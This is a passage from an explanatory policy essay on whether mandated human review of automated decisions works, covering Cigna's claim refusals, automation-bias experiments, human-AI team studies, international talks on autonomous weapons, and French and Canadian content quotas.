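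Ordinary review of a refusal could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had paid many small claims rather than refuse them. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the list. Officials expected to refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal. With ordinary review, those refusals would probably have cost more than they saved. The requirement to involve a doctor had protected patients by making small refusals unprofitable, and the program removed that protection even though a doctor still signed the refusals.

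Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built the system to speed up payment, and denied that doctors could reject claims without examining them. Alan Muney, who led the design, said his team had earlier built a similar system at UnitedHealthcare, and insurance executives said versions existed throughout the industry. This is consistent with competition spreading hollow review, though an insurer without rivals would also have wanted the savings. The program was a simple matching list, so none of this required advanced AI.

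American mortgage companies did something similar under a stricter requirement, in the robo-signing scandal of 2010. To repossess a home through the courts, they had to file sworn statements about the loan from someone who knew the facts, but staff signed these statements without reading them. Requiring an oath exposes signers to perjury charges, but it does not make their employers give them time to check the file.

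### What lawmakers assume about reviewers

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, bills and guidance documents from around the world. Of these, 20 restricted decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 stressed human discretion, and 7 called for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely. Green argues that restricting solely automated decisions gives agencies a reason to add a token reviewer, because even nominal human involvement may exempt a decision from the rule. Khan found the same incentive in some recent American bills, which would exempt a business from disclosing its use of AI if a person has reviewed the document.

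Green's larger complaint is that most of the evidence shows people are bad at the job these policies give them. London police judged a facial recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overruled pretrial algorithms, mostly to detain defendants the algorithms recommended releasing, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Green's evidence predates current AI systems, so newer experiments matter more for a mandate written now.

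### Following the machine

A reviewer with enough time and no scorecard may still defer to the machine because of automation bias. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this bias leads people to miss problems that the machine failed to flag and to follow wrong advice. Its strength varies with the task, the design of the software and how accountable people are for the result.

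*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 528 American adults recruited online. In each scenario, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three people to interview. Four of the candidates were equally qualified, two of them white and two not, and the fifth was plainly unsuitable. Some participants saw recommendations from a simulated AI that favoured candidates by race.

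Without recommendations, participants filling high-status jobs chose mostly white candidates 49.3 percent of the time. When the AI recommended only white candidates, they did so 90.4 percent of the time. When it recommended only non-white candidates, participants chose mostly non-white candidates 90.7 percent of the time. Hiring experience made no detectable difference, and in some conditions even people who rated the recommendations as poor moved towards them. Wilson and Caliskan (2025) conclude in a Brookings Institution article, *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, that laws requiring a human in the loop are not enough to deal with this influence.

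The experiment made it easy to defer to the AI. The four main candidates were equally good, so participants could follow the AI without choosing a worse one, and they saw too few cases to notice a pattern. The experiment shows how readily a biased system can steer people who have no strong reason to choose otherwise, but not how often they would pass over someone clearly better.

Doctors have more reason to resist bad advice, because a diagnosis is either right or wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six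 recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for the rest. After adjustment, the gap was 14 points. If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases where they appeared, the loss on those cases was about 28 points.

That trial had no group working without AI, so it cannot show whether bad advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did make this comparison. Wrong advice lowered accuracy significantly below the unaided level.

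Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among the most experienced. The suggestions were wrong in 12 of the 40 test cases, a far higher error rate than one would hope for in a product in use.

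Better AI may make required reviewers less likely to decide for themselves. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), recruiters given high-quality AI read résumés less carefully, and performed worse, than those given deliberately imperfect AI. Reviewers may therefore stop deciding over time because their firm bought better software, even if it never pressed them to. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, adds that people tend to rely more over time on software that gives direct answers, and that this reliance later makes them worse at spotting even obvious errors.

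### Does a person improve a capable AI?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found that, averaged across many experiments, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two did better alone. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a review that updates itself as new studies appear, now covers 420 papers. In its latest run, people with AI did better than people without it by 0.53 standard deviations. But in experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

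This does not quite answer whether a person improves on the machine alone, which is the question a mandate raises. In some experiments the person did better than the machine, so the shortfall against the machine alone must be smaller than 0.35, and may even be a gain. As AI improves, though, the machine will more often be the better of the two.

The effect of requiring human involvement depends heavily on what the person contributes. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 American-style generalists, including attending physicians and trainees, diagnosed written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76 percent and those without it 74 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who worked without it, yet doctors gained almost nothing from having access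 to it.

*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found the opposite in a question-answering contest. People alone got slightly more than a third of the questions right and the best AI on the team got about three-quarters, but the teams got 81.7 percent. People helped mainly by recognising which AI system was right, and only 7.7 percent of final answers differed from both systems' answers.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) offers a theory consistent with both results. How much a person adds depends on how much her information overlaps with the AI's, and on whether she accounts for the overlap. A reviewer is more useful if she has information that the AI lacks. A doctor who reads the same written summary as the AI may mistake its agreement for an independent second opinion, an error the paper calls correlation neglect.

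### Ways to give a reviewer influence

The simplest remedy is a minimum time for each case. If Cigna's doctors had been required to spend five minutes on every refusal, Cigna would have saved no wages by hurrying them. But a doctor can let the time pass without studying the case, and the participants in the résumé experiment followed the AI even when they had about a minute for each qualified candidate. A minimum can also become a target. PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for public health insurance, has republished reporting that Cigna's dashboards in 2022 listed four minutes for deciding whether to approve a treatment in advance. Medical directors complained that they could not do the job well in that time.

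A regulator can instead require the reviewer to find evidence that the machine did not use, as an earlier version of California's SB 947 would have done. The Cigna case shows how this can help. Nick van Terheyden appealed after Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, the condition the test was meant to detect. An outside doctor then read the medical record and found the test necessary. A firm can weaken this requirement by giving the reviewer a summary that the same AI wrote. The requirement is also expensive, because gathering fresh evidence may take longer than judging it.

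Asking reviewers to record their own decision before they see the machine's reduces over-reliance, according to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). Explanations from the AI reduce it only when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task unaided. A hurried reviewer can defeat the rule by entering anything and then switching to the machine's answer. A firm can also defeat it by revealing that answer in advance. Cigna's system sent doctors only the claims it had marked for refusal, so they knew the computer's conclusion as soon as a claim arrived. To prevent this, reviewers would have to receive an unlabelled mixture of approvals and refusals. They should also be free to change their first decision, since the teams in the question-answering contest did well largely by abandoning their first guesses.

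Regulators could also plant errors, as the researchers in Pakistan did, and count how many the reviewers catch. A reviewer who handles 40 cases a day, 250 days a year, sees 10,000 cases. If one in 50 were a test, she would face 200 tests a year, enough to estimate the share she catches to within about seven percentage points. A reviewer who approves everything would catch none. The firm must not choose the tests, because it could plant absurd errors or warn its staff, much as examiners falsified checks on the pilots of the Cessna jets. The regulator would also have to stop a planted refusal from reaching a real patient. A good score shows only that the reviewer notices errors, and her manager may still pressure her to let real ones through.

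Auditing how often reviewers disagree with the machine would be cheaper. European and British guidance suggests that regulators should treat an algorithm's decisions as fully automated if a person agrees with it too often. But a low rate of disagreement can mean either that the machine is accurate or that the reviewer is idle. In this invented example, each reviewer reverses nine of 1,000 decisions.

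| | Accurate machine, careful reviewer | Poor machine, idle reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions by the machine | 10 | 100 |
| Decisions the reviewer reverses | 9 | 9 |
| Reversals that correct an error | 7 | 1 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 5 | 107 |

To tell the two apart, an auditor has to find out which decisions were wrong, for instance by having a separate team decide a random sample of cases again. Otherwise, a firm can tell its staff to reverse a fixed share of cases, and the idle reviewer in the table could meet any such quota by picking cases at random.

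Reviewers may also disagree with the AI for show. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) studied workers assisted by an AI that was right 85 percent of the time. When others could see how much they relied on it, they gained less from its advice, and a quarter of those who would otherwise have beaten the AI's accuracy no longer did. An audit that treats agreement as a sign of laziness could have the same effect.

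### Blame without control

The remaining remedy is to make reviewers personally liable for what they approve. This gives them a reason to read the file, but it also suits the firm. Madeleine Elish, a researcher cited by Khan, uses the term "moral crumple zone" to describe how workers absorb responsibility when a system they do not control fails. Just as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the worker takes the blame and protects those who designed or bought the system.

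Green gives an example from Detroit, where police arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the officers, and the chief called their investigation sloppy. The department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. The officers could have investigated better, but the department's leaders, not the officers, had chosen to use a system that the chief himself had said was wrong 96 percent of the time.

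Liability can also make a reviewer more likely to follow the machine, because she can defend a mistake it recommended more easily than one of her own. And she may be unable to afford the fines. Suppose the machine gets 1 percent of her 10,000 cases a year wrong and she misses half of those errors. A fine of $1,000 for each would cost her $50,000 a year, so she would take the job only if her employer agreed to cover it.

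A regulator would do better to fine the firm directly, since the firm sets the reviewer's workload and decides whether she may overrule the machine. California has considered bills along these lines. Khan reports that one would shield health workers from liability when an AI system causes harm. An early version of another, covering critical infrastructure, would have banned performance targets that might pressure workers to accept a model's recommendations.

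A fair system of liability also depends on knowing what the person was there to do. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, argue that lawmakers often add a person to make up for something a machine does badly, without considering how the two will work together. They call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A person and a machine together can fail in ways neither would alone. The paper lists several roles a person might serve, and a reviewer who never changes an outcome can fill some of them.

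| Role | What the person is there to do | Could someone who never changes an outcome do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | Catch errors and bias | No |
| Resilience | Take over when the system fails | Yes, until it fails |
| Justification | Give reasons for the decision | Only if she understands it |
| Dignity | Ensure that a human being considers the person affected | Only if she really considers the case |
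| Accountability | Answer for the result | Only by taking blame for others |
| Friction | Slow the system down | Yes, if her work takes time |
| "Warm body" | Keep a human job in existence | Yes |

Most mandates do not say which of these purposes the reviewer is meant to serve. That makes hollow compliance hard to prosecute, because a firm whose reviewer corrects nothing can say she was there to take responsibility for the decision or to explain it. The difficulty is even greater when soldiers approve an AI system's targets in seconds.

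### When the reviewer decides worse than the machine

Suppose the remedies work, and the reviewer reads the file, forms her own view and overrules the machine when she disagrees. If her judgment is worse than the machine's, the decisions will be worse than if she had simply approved the machine's. Green notes that agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to check it.

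One option is to let people supply facts and leave the judgment to the software. The packer's manager knows he moved her to heavier goods, so he could add this to her record and have the software assess her again. He would not have to predict better than the software. But he would no longer decide whether she keeps her job, so a mandate that required only this would protect her from one kind of error without keeping a person in charge.

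A reviewer who is no better than the machine can also be worth requiring, because review makes each decision more expensive. Before Cigna automated its refusals, the cost of a doctor's time discouraged it from refusing small claims, whether or not the doctor judged them well. But a fee on each refusal might do the same more cheaply, and would leave the doctor free to see patients.

Green proposes moving human judgment to an earlier stage. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it in writing, with evidence that any human oversight of it works, and the public would have to review and approve the justification. People would then decide whether to use the system rather than have to check each result. Applied to private firms, this would change who bears the cost of a mandate. The cost of reviewing claims rises roughly in proportion to their number, but a system costs roughly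 the same to evaluate however many claims it handles. If an evaluation cost $500,000, an insurer with ten million claims a year would pay five cents a claim in the first year, and one with 100,000 claims would pay $5. Small firms would need to share systems or evaluations to keep up.

This would not satisfy someone who wants a person to decide her case. She needs a reviewer with real influence over the decision, and has to accept that reviewer's mistakes. If the law gives every patient such a reviewer, some of those mistakes will affect people who would have preferred that the machine decide.

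## Can rival states hold each other to human control of weapons?

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. Once someone has switched it on, it compares what its sensors pick up with a stored description of a target and attacks when the two match. The person who launched it may therefore not know exactly what it will hit, or when or where, as A News explains. A drone that a pilot steers into a tank by video is not autonomous. An autonomous weapon does not need AI, since a simple sensor can trigger it.

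People can keep control of such a weapon at different moments:

- They can approve each strike, so that the software finds a target and then waits.
- They can supervise with a veto. Some naval guns fire at incoming missiles unless an operator stops them.
- They can set limits beforehand, such as a type of target, an area and a time, and then leave the weapon alone. Israel's Harpy drone circles over an area and dives into radars that it detects.

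Approving each strike keeps most of the decision with a person, but it takes time that an army may not have. A missile flying at 700 metres a second covers 14 kilometres in 20 seconds. A veto is faster, but it works only if the operator can tell within those seconds that the machine is wrong. Limits set beforehand take no time in battle, but nobody reconsiders them if a school bus drives into the area.

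### Meaningful human control

The British campaign group Article 36 popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. It refers to a contested standard that people must keep enough understanding of, and influence over, a weapon's use of force. Article 36 included the word "meaningful" to rule out cases where an operator presses a button whenever a computer prompts him.

The US defence department had chosen different words a year earlier, in its Directive 3000.09 of 2012. The directive, revised in 2023, says that weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise this judgment by deciding where and when to release a weapon that then finds its own targets, so nobody has to approve each strike.

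The directive mainly regulates how such weapons enter service. Under the 2023 version, senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins and again before troops receive it. They look for evidence that it will work as intended in realistic conditions and that its makers have reduced the risk of unintended attacks. Some weapons are exempt from this review, including supervised ones that defend bases and crewed ships against sudden attack. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive it for "urgent military need", which officials are most likely to see during a war, when they also have the strongest reason to relax their standards. The directive is also one country's internal policy, which the department can rewrite without other countries' agreement.

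Diplomats have since tried several other formulas.

| Wording | Where it comes from | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control | Campaigners and many governments that want a treaty | How much understanding and time the person needs |
| Appropriate levels of human judgment | US Directive 3000.09 | Whether judgment before launch is enough |
| Context-appropriate human judgement and control | UN draft of December 2025 | Which contexts call for more control, and when |
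| Good faith human judgement and care | US proposal of March 2026 | Whether the person can stop or redirect the weapon |

The American proposal describes how a person should behave but not what power she must have over the machine. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*, the US delegation refused the term "human control" in March 2026, arguing that such a standard is not required by existing law and could restrict legitimate military capabilities. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* attributes the underlying question to the chair of the UN talks: must a person exercise control while the weapon selects and engages its target, or can she do so earlier?

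### Approval in 20 seconds

Even a rule that someone must approve every strike may achieve little. In April 2024 the magazine +972 and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call published six Israeli intelligence officers' accounts of Lavender, an AI system used in the war in Gaza to mark people as suspected members of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and added nothing beyond a stamp of approval. The officers said the main check was whether the target was a man, although the army knew the system was wrong in about one case in ten.

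The Israeli army denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was a terrorist. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. The officers spoke anonymously, and outsiders cannot check how long approvals usually took.

If the officers are right, one of them could approve 180 targets in an hour, and about 18 of those people would be wrongly identified. Automation bias would make the errors even harder to notice. Lavender was not an autonomous weapon, because people approved the targets and other people dropped the bombs. An agreement that required only human approval would therefore have permitted everything the officers described.

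### Twelve years of talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its protocols cover arms such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol.

From 2024 to 2026 a group of government experts spent 30 days in formal meetings on "elements of an instrument". Their mandate left open whether the instrument would be binding. The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, summarised the elements a week later, as recorded in the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. They include a description of the weapons, a statement that the law of armed conflict applies to them, prohibitions based on that law, and measures to reduce risk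 and assign responsibility. They also require control and human judgment to ensure that attacks comply with the law.

The description depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. In a statement on the last day, recorded by the UN, the chair also said that a weapon can fall outside the description if officers pick out the particular enemy formation it attacks. A weapon falls inside if officers specify only a class of target, such as tanks, and it decides which ones to attack.

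The report won consensus partly because its text was weakened. Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on this, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The final text dropped references to design and development, to ethics, and to whether a weapon is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. According to the chair's explanation in the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he had already removed one paragraph because some delegations would not accept "shall", which sounded like a treaty, and "should" might have weakened duties they already had.

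The word order also changed, from human judgement and control in the draft in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) to "control and human judgment" in the September text, as the American and Turkish delegates quoted it. The United States, which had refused "human control" in March, praised these paragraphs as a critical advance. Türkiye stated for the record that they create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct human control. States that disagree about when a person must decide could therefore all accept the same wording.

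### What each side wants

Russia told the September meeting that human control helps weapons comply with the law, but that each state should choose its own form of control. It saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and argued that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war. The United States asked for more time, probably several years, to work out how existing law applies. It also suggested that states voluntarily tell each other how they follow that law. India wanted further deliberation and opposed stigmatizing new technology.

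Austria, which supports a treaty, told the same meeting that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute, and that another mandate for discussion alone would not resolve the remaining issues. By then 76 states favoured negotiations on binding rules, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties. Human Rights Watch (2026), with Amnesty International and the coalition Stop Killer Robots, called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol.

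The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, wants limits on targets as well as human control. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, because a machine may fail to recognise that a soldier is wounded or surrendering. It would restrict other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars, since other objects can change use, as when a bus carries soldiers in the morning and civilians in the afternoon. This rule would be easier to apply than one about human judgment, because investigators can see what a weapon hit without knowing what its operator was thinking. The experts' report adopted neither proposal.

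In October 2026 the General Assembly's First Committee, where all UN members discuss disarmament, approved a resolution calling for negotiations. It passed by 163 votes to five, with the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea opposed, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026). An earlier resolution passed in 2024 by 166 votes to three, and the United States was not among the opponents, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025). The majority is almost the same size, but it no longer includes the United States, which has the largest military budget.

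At the convention's Review Conference in November, seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed opening negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing without human control. Russia's procedural objections led to the cancellation of several formal meetings, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Delegates reached a compromise after 4 a.m. on 21 November, giving the experts two more years to "elaborate" an instrument. In 2028 the experts are to recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol or something weaker, according to A News. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the compromise a significant achievement, while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

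Supporters could instead negotiate a treaty through the General Assembly, where no single state has a veto. But it would bind only the states that joined, and the main producers of these weapons could stay out. Barrett's work on treaties suggests that wide membership is easiest to get when members give up little.

The 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines shows that a weapons treaty can have influence without the major military powers, but that members may leave when they fear war with a state outside it. Governments negotiated the ban outside the Geneva convention, and Russia, China and the United States never joined. More than 160 states did, and the ban helped to make these mines disreputable even among some that stayed out. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states kept to it for years although neighbouring Russia had not joined, but in 2025 they decided to leave because they saw a growing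 danger of Russian attack.

### Why an army would give up control

The war in Ukraine shows how quickly that danger can change what an army wants from its weapons. Both sides jam the radio link between small attack drones and their pilots, often in the last moments of an attack, when the drone is low and close to the jammers. One answer is to let the pilot mark a target on the screen and have software steer the drone the rest of the way.

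Kateryna Bondar (2025), in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, estimated that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. An army would then need about 125 to 143 drones to hit 100 targets, instead of 500 to 1,000. These estimates don't come from a controlled trial, but even a much smaller gain would be hard for an army at war to refuse.

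In these attacks a pilot still chooses the target. The next step is to let software choose the target if the link fails before the pilot has marked one. Activists say that drones able to strike independently have already been used in a few places but are not yet widespread, according to AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Public information often does not show how much a person was involved in a particular attack.

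Jamming does not always force an army to hand control of its drones to software. Both sides in Ukraine also fly drones that receive the pilot's commands through a trailing fibre-optic cable, which radio jammers cannot disrupt. The cable adds weight and limits range, but it lets the pilot stay in control throughout the flight. Technology can therefore reduce the disadvantage of keeping people involved, as well as increase it.

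Even with the cable, each drone needs its own pilot. If an army launches 600 drones an hour and each flies for 20 minutes, about 200 are in the air at any moment, and they need 200 pilots. If the drones chose their own targets and one person could supervise 20 of them, the army would need ten people. A country with fewer soldiers than its enemy has the most to gain from needing fewer people to operate its drones.

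Armies have their own reasons to keep some control, since an unpredictable weapon may hit their own troops or start a fight that no commander wanted. A treaty could safely rely on those reasons while control helps armies win battles, but it must also hold them to human control when keeping it would make them lose.

### What could an inspector check?

Arms control has usually dealt with things that inspectors can count or measure. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, give an example from the treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. The treaty prohibited only one of two Soviet missiles that looked identical from the outside, and inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Fujimoto and Benz find no comparable test for AI.

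Two drones with the same airframe, camera and explosive may differ only in whether their software waits for human approval. Even if an inspector examined the code, an update could change it later the same day. States are also unlikely to show their code to enemies. In September, Türkiye stated for the record that the experts' report must not be read as requiring anyone to share source code or training data.

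Watching the drones in use does not settle the matter either. If a drone keeps attacking after jamming cuts its link, its software may have chosen the target, or a pilot may have chosen it before the link failed. A radio on board proves only that someone could have given approval. Armies can learn more by taking apart captured drones, since a drone with no link cannot receive human approval after launch. But this evidence comes mostly in wartime, after a broken promise has already done harm.

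The experts' capability-based description would help a little, because an inspector would need to know only whether the weapon had an autonomous mode, not whether it was on. But the report does not ban every weapon with such a mode, and an inspector still could not see whether a person had used it properly.

Suppose that, in the earlier model, two states with r = 6, c = 1 and v = 3 agree to keep people in control, and the only punishment for cheating is that the other state delegates too. A state that cheats gains 4 if its rival never notices and loses 2 if the rival notices at once. Cheating therefore brings an expected gain unless the chance of detection is at least two in three. If the advantage at stake, r, is 60 instead of 6, the required chance rises to about 97 percent.

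Suspicion can also break the agreement even when nobody has cheated. In the first case, a state that keeps its promise expects to lose 6 times the probability that its rival is secretly delegating. If it puts that probability above a third, it expects to lose more than 2, which is what it would lose if both sides openly delegated. An honest state may therefore lose the agreement if it cannot show its rival what its software does.

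### Two promises that were cheaper to keep

Rival powers have accepted limits on weapons under the same convention before. A 1995 protocol bans laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently. More than 100 states have joined, including the United States, Russia and China. The protocol was the first ban since the nineteenth century on a weapon that armies had not yet used widely.

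The ban on blinding lasers did require a sacrifice, since the US Army dropped a portable laser weapon in 1995 that it had been close to producing. But armies had other ways to stop an enemy soldier, and they kept the lasers they valued most. The protocol does not cover lasers that measure distance or guide bombs, nor accidental blinding by a laser aimed at enemy optical equipment. It has no inspection system, although a doctor who examines injured soldiers may be able to recognise the effects of a forbidden weapon. An army that broke the ban would gain little and would leave evidence behind. Autonomous weapons, by contrast, promise an advantage in many kinds of fighting, and the damage from a strike does not show whether a person or a machine chose the target.

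In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, then the presidents of the United States and China, affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was not a treaty and included no way to verify compliance. Each side gave up little by making it, because each already had a strong reason to keep people in control. A state whose missiles can survive a first strike does not need a machine that retaliates within seconds, and few leaders would want software to start a nuclear war without them. In the model's terms, r is close to zero and v is very high, so each state would keep people in charge whatever the other did.

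The statement also covers only the decision to use the weapons. Fujimoto and Benz report that the US defence department plans to bring nuclear command and communications into a wider network in which AI analyses incoming information for commanders. A president might then make the final decision based on a warning that an AI system had sorted and summarised.

Other governments met resistance when they sought a broader commitment. A 2025 UN resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications called for human control and oversight to be maintained. It passed by 118 votes to nine, with 44 abstentions, and the United States, Russia, France and Britain voted against it, according to the UN. The votes show that the presidents' agreement on a single sentence did not extend to command, control and communications systems. They do not show that the four states want machines to launch missiles,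 since a state can oppose a resolution for its wording or its sponsors.

### When one supplier refuses

States buy much of their AI from private companies, so a supplier might insist on human control even where no treaty requires it. Anthropic tried this in early 2026. It had a contract with the US defence department worth up to $200 million, and the department wanted its AI suppliers to accept any lawful use of their models. Anthropic refused two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that it refused the weapons use because today's AI was not reliable enough to run them, and he offered to work with the department to improve its reliability.

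In February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened to stop military contractors from using its models in their work for his department. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington left a separate designation in force.

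The contract was a small loss for Anthropic, which had billions of dollars in revenue. The designation was much more dangerous because it could drive away customers who had no view on autonomous weapons. Anthropic also gained some customers, and within days its app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store.

Within hours of Trump's order, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the department. OpenAI said its models would not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The department's policy, Directive 3000.09, requires only appropriate human judgment, and the department can change it, so on this point the condition adds little to the department's own rules.

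The dispute is an imperfect test of the competitive penalty because the most serious harm came from an angry customer with government powers, and because the dispute was also about surveillance. Still, it shows that one supplier's refusal does not necessarily keep people in control of weapons if another supplier will take the work. Civilian AI laws that exclude military systems will not prevent this. A law that bound every American supplier would, but it would leave the United States facing rival states whose suppliers had no such duty.

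## Can quotas protect human-made culture?

Campaigners for human control of weapons want a rule that covers every attack. A quota is milder because it reserves a share of a market for one kind of work and leaves the rest to competition. A ban on AI music would keep it off the radio, while a 40 percent quota for human-made songs would let stations fill the other 60 percent however they liked. A quota suits culture if the aim is for people to keep making songs and finding listeners, even if some other songs have no human author. It also costs stations less than a ban, since they give up cheaper or more popular music for only part of their airtime.

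Governments have long used content quotas. Kyle and Niu (2017), in *Strategic responses to cultural quotas*, cite a count that found fewer than 30 countries without them. But these quotas protect a language or a national industry, so they are better evidence on whether reserving a share of content works than on how to define a human-made song.

### Four ways to reserve a share

In the early 1990s some private radio stations in France played as little as 5 percent French-language music. A 1994 law required 40 percent, half of it from new performers or new releases. Provendier and Victory (2019), two members of parliament, explain how the regulator counts songs in *Mission « flash » sur les quotas de chansons francophones*. A song qualifies if more than half of its sung text is in French or a regional language, so a French band that sings in English doesn't help a station meet its quota. On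 weekdays, only songs played between 6:30 a.m. and 10:30 p.m. count. Some formats have their own rates, from 60 percent for stations that play old favourites to 15 percent for those that specialise in new music.

Canada's quota for radio music depends on who made the song. Commercial stations must play 35 percent Canadian music each week, according to Heart FM's *CRTC updates definition for Canadian radio content*. The regulator, the Canadian Radio-television and Telecommunications Commission (CRTC), uses a test called MAPL, which stands for music, artist, performance and lyrics. A song normally counts as Canadian if at least two of the four are Canadian. Television programmes and films earn credit for each key creative job held by a Canadian, and under a new system they need a score of at least 60 percent, as 106.9 The X reports.

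The European Union requires video streaming services to make at least 30 percent of their catalogues European works and to display those works prominently. A service can meet the quota with old films that hardly anyone watches.

South Korea requires cinemas to show Korean films on a set number of days a year. In 2006 it halved that number under pressure from the United States during negotiations over a free trade agreement. Canada has faced similar pressure. In May 2026 its broadcasting regulator, the CRTC, decided that large foreign streaming services should spend at least 15 percent of their Canadian revenue on Canadian programmes. Less than two weeks later, the government told it to reconsider, citing costs to the industry and to consumers, according to Cassels' *Not So Fast* (2026). BNN Bloomberg's *CRTC to go ahead with implementing Cancon streaming rules* (2026) reports that Canada's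 efforts to regulate streaming contributed to the end of its trade talks with the United States, but that the regulator would continue implementing the rules.

### How French stations met their quota

The best measurements of a quota's effects come from French radio. Kyle and Niu studied 34 stations that together held more than 90 percent of the market, using a log of 11.5 million songs played between January 2013 and April 2016. In the hours when the quota applied, stations played about 1.5 minutes more French-language music per quarter of an hour than at other times, a large difference given the average of 3.1 minutes. This may overstate the gain for the whole day, because stations could have moved French songs out of the night and into the hours that count.

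Stations also moved French songs away from their biggest audiences. As the audience grew, they cut French-language music by about 10 percent and English-language music by only 3 percent, mostly to make room for advertising and talk. Listeners who dislike French songs might have caused part of this pattern by switching off. To allow for that, Kyle and Niu predicted audience size from the hour, the type of day and the month, since people commute at much the same times whatever the radio plays. This method cannot rule out that programmers had other reasons to choose different music for the morning. But a Nielsen BDS study for the Canadian regulator found the same pattern in Quebec, where stations played the lowest share of French-language music during the morning and afternoon commutes.

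Suppose a station has 300,000 listeners during four peak hours and 100,000 during the other 12 hours that count toward the quota. It fills 25 percent of its peak music time with French songs and 45 percent of the rest, so French songs fill exactly 40 percent of the total. Yet they make up only 35 percent of the music people hear. A quota for human decisions would encourage the same response. If people had to decide 40 percent of insurance claims, an insurer could give them the smallest and simplest claims.

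Provendier and Victory report that, to meet the quota, some stations used to play 60 French titles in a burst early in the morning, which is why the regulator now ignores short extracts. Others repeated the same few songs. According to The Independent, ten songs made up 74 percent of the French music on the station NRJ and 67 percent on its rival Skyrock.

Parliament responded in 2016 by limiting repetition. The ten French songs that a station plays most can fill no more than half of its quota, as Mediapart explained when MPs proposed the change. For example, a station might play 100 songs a day, of which 40 must be in French. If it plays its top ten French songs 30 times in total, only 20 of those plays count. It then needs 20 plays of other French songs, bringing its total to 50 French plays. In return, stations that committed to more varied music could have their quota cut by five percentage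 points.

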